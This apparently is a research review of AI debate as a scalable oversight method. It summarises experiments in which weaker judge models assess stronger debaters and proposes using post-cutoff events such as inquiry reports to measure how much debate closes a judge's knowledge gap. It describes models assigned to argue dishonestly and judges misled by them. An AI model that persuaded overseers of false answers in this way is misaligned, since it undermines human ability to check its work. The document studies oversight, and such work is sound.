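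The 2026 study *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In each debate, a stronger model proposed a solution, another copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Debate was compared with consultancy, in which the stronger model defended its own solution. Judges were scored by macro-F1, which weights performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally. Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two.

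Debate helped in pairs where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a program that was supposed to recognise when it could not build a tree with a requested total. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total with three nodes is five, so a request for a total of three had to fail. The judge worked through that case and rejected the program, which it had accepted without the critic. In one of the pairs that debate did not help, the judge had done such checking in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy but only 31% in debate. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the pairs that debate helped were also the most capable.

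A judge can't check claims about new events this way, because it can't work out from first principles who won an election. It can only compare the arguments with each other and with the quotations. But debaters who have the source certainly know something the judge doesn't, an advantage the critics in the two unsuccessful pairs apparently lacked.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works better for supplying missing information than for changing a belief. Their human judges benefited from debate but not from consultancy, where accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%. When models were instructed to hold a false general belief, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.13% to 8.08% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.54% to only 20.2%. The explanation is tentative because the instruction itself may have made the models less likely to change their answers. Even so, it is another reason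 to leave out questions on which the judge has an outdated belief.

### Debates about invented worlds

An experimenter can also write a text that no model has seen. In a small 2026 experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three imaginary continents and 106 questions about them. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a state's economy relative to its rival's. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated the answer. The judge was either a third copy or the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

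The judge could also submit a limited number of assertions to a checking model that had the description. The checker returned "yes" if the description supported the assertion, "no" if the description contradicted it, and "not addressed" otherwise. The table shows the percentage of debates the dishonest debater won, by the number of checks allowed. Each figure covers 318 debates, except the one for 20 checks, which covers 39.

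| Judge | None | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6 | 21.4 | 26.1 | 23.0 | not tested |

A single check raised the larger judge's errors from about 6 debates to 28, which is unlikely to be chance. In most of the new errors, the judge asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the checker rejected it. For example, the judge asked whether a government had paid a fine "without dispute". The checker answered "no", but it should have answered "not addressed", because the text said that the government had paid and did not mention a dispute. The smaller judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and took that as a reason to believe the rest.

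The larger judge's 98% accuracy without any checks is surprisingly high for a model that knew nothing about the continents. The judge may have been able to guess many answers from how plausible they sounded, but the published results do not include blind accuracy, which would help test this. Llama may also have argued badly for the wrong side. The harm from checking is easier to interpret than the high accuracy without checks, because the judge saw the same debates in both conditions.

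### The nearest experiments with recent events

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, had groups of models discuss 250 Polymarket questions that resolved between September and December 2025. Three copies of GPT-5.4 mini read documents from before the outcome, exchanged arguments and gave probabilities, which the system averaged. There was no judge, no copy had to defend an assigned answer, and none had a source that contained the outcome. The experiment therefore tests forecasting, not whether a judge can supervise better-informed models.

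In a debate on new events, debaters should probably show each other and the judge their arguments and quotations, but not how confident they are. When all three copies of the model read the same documents and saw each other's probabilities, their average Brier score was 0.182, slightly worse than the 0.178 from always answering with the overall rate of "yes" outcomes. The score improved to 0.165 when each copy had some documents of its own and the copies exchanged only arguments with citations. On these questions, exchanging only cited arguments worked just as well when every copy had the same documents, but on a second set of questions, separate documents still helped.

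*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used real claims about COVID-19, chosen because people already had views about them, so they test whether debate can overcome a prior belief. Human judges' accuracy rose by 6.9% with debate and fell by 1.3% with consultancy.

In pilot debates, Elasky and colleagues found that models reached correct answers through illogical steps. To check whether the models had memorised the answers, the researchers collected mathematics olympiad problems from the first months of 2026, but the models still reached correct answers through illogical steps. New mathematics problems don't create the kind of gap that new events do, because a capable judge can solve them without a source.

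### A design for new events

Suppose an official inquiry into a railway accident publishes a 60-page report in October 2026, and the debate question is whether the report mainly blamed the signalling or the track. The judge is a model whose downloadable weights came out before October, so it cannot have read the report in training. The accident should be recent, because news coverage of an older one might already have pointed to the cause. If the inquiry released a draft or a summary in July, the judge's weights must have come out before July instead.

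The experimenter writes the two answers in matching words, tests the judge on the question alone, and keeps the questions on which the judge favors neither answer. New runs on these questions then measure its blind accuracy. The runs used for selection should not count toward that figure, because a question may have passed by luck.

The judge then answers each question with access to the report, which gives the informed accuracy. The experimenter should fix the question set before running any debates, since dropping inconvenient questions afterwards could raise the result.

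In the debate, two copies of a stronger model read the same report and argue for the answers assigned to them. They then swap sides, so that neither answer benefits from a better debater. Three rounds with a word limit would match the design used by Khan and colleagues. A one-round version would also be worth running, because neither they nor Kenton and colleagues found that model judges benefited from more rounds. Human judges may need more rounds, since a quarter of the mistaken verdicts in Michael and colleagues' debates involved a judge who stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

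Long sources matter because debaters can quote only a small part of them in each round. In Michael's experiment, the two debaters could together quote up to 500 characters a round from a story of about 27,700 characters, or 1.8% of it. They could quote a sixth of a 3,000-character news report in one round. A news report also tends to state the answer in its first sentence. The honest debater would quote that sentence, the tool would verify it, and the debate would end without testing whether the judge can weigh competing arguments. Inquiry reports, court judgments and scientific papers are better sources, especially for questions that require several passages. For example, the experimenter could ask which of two causes an inquiry considered more important when it criticised both.

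The invented-worlds experiment shows why the quotation tool should check only the exact words, not whether a paraphrase is true. A verified quotation can still be irrelevant or out of context, so the judge should see the sentences around it, and the opponent should be able to reply. In Michael's debates, the interface displayed all the quotations in the order they appeared in the story, which helped the judge see how they fitted together.

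The experimenter must also check that the dishonest debater can argue persuasively. Both debaters have read the report, so one of them has to argue against what it has just read. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions they agree with. If the dishonest debater argues weakly, debate will look more effective than it would be against a more persuasive liar. One test is to let the dishonest debater argue alone as a consultant and see how often the judge believes it.

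### Choosing a fair consultancy

In the standard consultancy, the same model argues alone, once for each answer, with as many words as the two debaters combined. On new events, consultancy may be a very weak baseline. Most of the judges in the FutureBench experiment adopted the false answer from a single report more than 80% of the time. A judge that always believed its consultant would be right exactly half the time, since the consultant argues for each answer once, and almost any debate would do better.

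*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an alternative called open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. This is closer to ordinary use of a chatbot, but it has the opposite problem, that a judge can score well by believing everything. In Kenton and colleagues' tasks with an article, the consultant chose correctly 88% of the time, so such a judge would have scored 88%. With a clear report of a new event, the score could be nearly 100%. The experimenter can run both kinds of consultancy and report the judge's accuracy separately for consultants defending right and wrong answers.

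*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adds a comparison called double consultancy, in which two experts write their arguments independently and the judge reads both. If one expert defends each answer, the judge hears both sides, but neither expert can reply to the other. If judges do no better with debate than with double consultancy, the experiment shows that hearing both sides is useful, but not that the experts' replies to each other help.

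### What share of the gap a debate closes

The results of different experiments are easier to compare as a share of the knowledge gap:

share of gap closed = (accuracy after debate − blind accuracy) / (informed accuracy − blind accuracy).

The share of the gap closed is 0% if debate adds nothing and 100% if it helps the judge as much as the source does. It is negative if debate makes the judge worse, and meaningless if the source doesn't help. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, debate closed 62% of the gap for the model judge, and consultancy closed 13%. For Michael and colleagues' human judges, the shares are about 80% for debate and about 56% for consultancy, if blind accuracy was 50%. For Khan and colleagues' human judges, the share for debate is 97% if their informed accuracy was 89%, but 86% if it was 92.5%, so a small error in informed accuracy can change the share considerably.

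Suppose the judge in the railway experiment has a blind accuracy of 52%, an informed accuracy of 92% and an accuracy of 76% after debate. The debate has closed (76 − 52) / (92 − 52) = 60% of the gap between blind and informed accuracy. If another judge has the same informed accuracy but a blind accuracy of 80%, a debate that closes 60% of its gap raises its accuracy to only 87.2%, since (87.2 − 80) / (92 − 80) = 60%.

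The second result is much harder to measure. Let B, D and I be the blind, debate and informed accuracies as fractions, s the share, and n the number of questions in each condition. If each condition has its own questions, the variance of the estimated share is approximately

[D(1 − D) + (1 − s)²B(1 − B) + s²I(1 − I)] / [n(I − B)²].

The numerator is 0.249 for the first judge and 0.164 for the second, so the second judge's answers vary less. But the squared gap in the denominator is 0.16 for the first judge and 0.0144 for the second. The experimenter therefore needs about 600 questions per condition for the first judge and about 4,400 for the second to estimate the share to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence.

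An experiment needs fewer questions with a model judge, because the judge remembers nothing between runs and can answer the same question blind, after a debate and with the source. Questions it gets right in all three conditions then cancel out when the conditions are compared. If the judge guesses between the two options whenever it doesn't know the answer, and its guesses are independent across conditions, about 590 questions are enough in the first case and 3,400 in the second. At the rate of Lai and Huang's newest questions, about 180 a month, collecting them would take a little over three months or about nineteen. By then the experimenter may well want a newer judge, and many of the questions would be about events before its training cutoff. These figures also assume that the questions are about unrelated events.

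Along with the share, the experimenter should report the three accuracies and how many right answers the debate turned into wrong ones, since the share does not show this.

### New events, hidden stories and invented worlds

New events are the most realistic material. An overseer or a model judge can assess arguments about a railway inquiry using general knowledge of trains and inquiries. New events also avoid a problem with fiction, where the answer sometimes depends on what the question writer had in mind. Michael and colleagues' debaters rated the official answer as completely ambiguous in 10% of cases, and a faulty question contributed to 13% of the judges' errors in debates. Real sources can also be wrong or disputed, but the experimenter can ask what a report concluded instead of what happened.

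The drawback of realism is that the judge can guess the answer. Recent models were close to chance on news claims with matched wording, but GPT-6 Sol could predict about four in five biomedical findings. Hidden stories are usually harder to guess, although Khan's human judges were right 60% of the time. Invented worlds can remove the problem. The experimenter writes two versions of a world that differ only in the answer and tosses a coin to decide which one the debaters receive. The judge's blind accuracy is then 50% on average, however capable it is. For news, the equivalent is a contest between two evenly matched sides. *LLMLagBench* cites a US Open semi-final as a poor test of a model's knowledge because it has only two possible winners. A debate has two options anyway, so this is not a problem as long as the judge has no reason to favour one player.

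The main weakness of hidden stories is leakage, because the judge may have read them in training. The QuALITY stories are freely available on Project Gutenberg, and Michael and colleagues warned in 2023 that GPT-4 had probably trained on them. The 48% blind accuracy of Khan's model judge is reassuring but may not rule out leakage, since a judge that can't recall a story from the question alone might recognise it when a debater quotes a passage. A correct answer reached this way would be credited to debate. A text published after the judge's release avoids this risk if the judge can't search for it. An invented world is equally safe until someone publishes it.

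The three kinds of material also age differently. QuALITY's questions have been public for years, so newer models may have seen the answers as well as the stories. New events stay usable for a fixed judge, but not for later judges that have been trained on them. An experimenter can invent a new world whenever a new judge comes out and control which parts of it the judge knows. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) does something similar with an imaginary cutoff of December 2035, training models to decline questions about invented events they have never seen.

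Invented worlds are therefore a good way to test the prompts, the quotation tool and the dishonest debater with little effort. They are a weaker basis for conclusions about oversight, because a page of model-written history is much simpler than a real inquiry and the judge has little relevant knowledge to apply. New events would be the better choice for the main experiment, with a few coin-toss worlds to check that the judge isn't benefiting from clues in the wording.

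### Missing facts and missing ability

Kenton and colleagues' objection to gaps made only of missing information is the most serious, and it applies to both new events and hidden stories. The railway judge can recognise the right answer as soon as it sees the right paragraph, but no paragraph would be enough for someone assessing a flawed proof or a subtle security hole. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, as do Michael and colleagues.

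The results above strengthen the objection. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, judges with the article always beat judges with a debate, so debate was an indirect way of giving the judge part of the text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage shrinks once the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from finding evidence rather than assessing it. An experiment on new events could succeed for the same reason and show little about whether debate helps with arguments that are too hard for the judge.

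An experimenter can measure a gap in facts and control its size. Blind and informed accuracy show how much the judge lacks on each question, and giving the judge part of the source can narrow the gap. Gaps in ability are harder to measure. Carro and colleagues relied on general benchmark rankings to show that their debater was stronger than their judges, and acknowledge that the gap may have been too narrow for some of the judges. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports the same problem with relying on differences between models. If debate fails in an experiment that relies on a gap in ability, the reason may be that debate doesn't work or that the debaters had nothing to teach the judge. The second explanation is much less likely when the debaters have a new source.

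This reply justifies using new events to study one part of oversight, but the missing part is just as important. An experimenter can study some of that part with the same questions by giving the judge both the source and the debate. If the judge does better than with the source alone, the debaters must have helped it understand what it had read. Long technical papers would suit this test, particularly with a weaker judge that often misreads them. The railway judge could gain only eight points, because its informed accuracy is already 92%.
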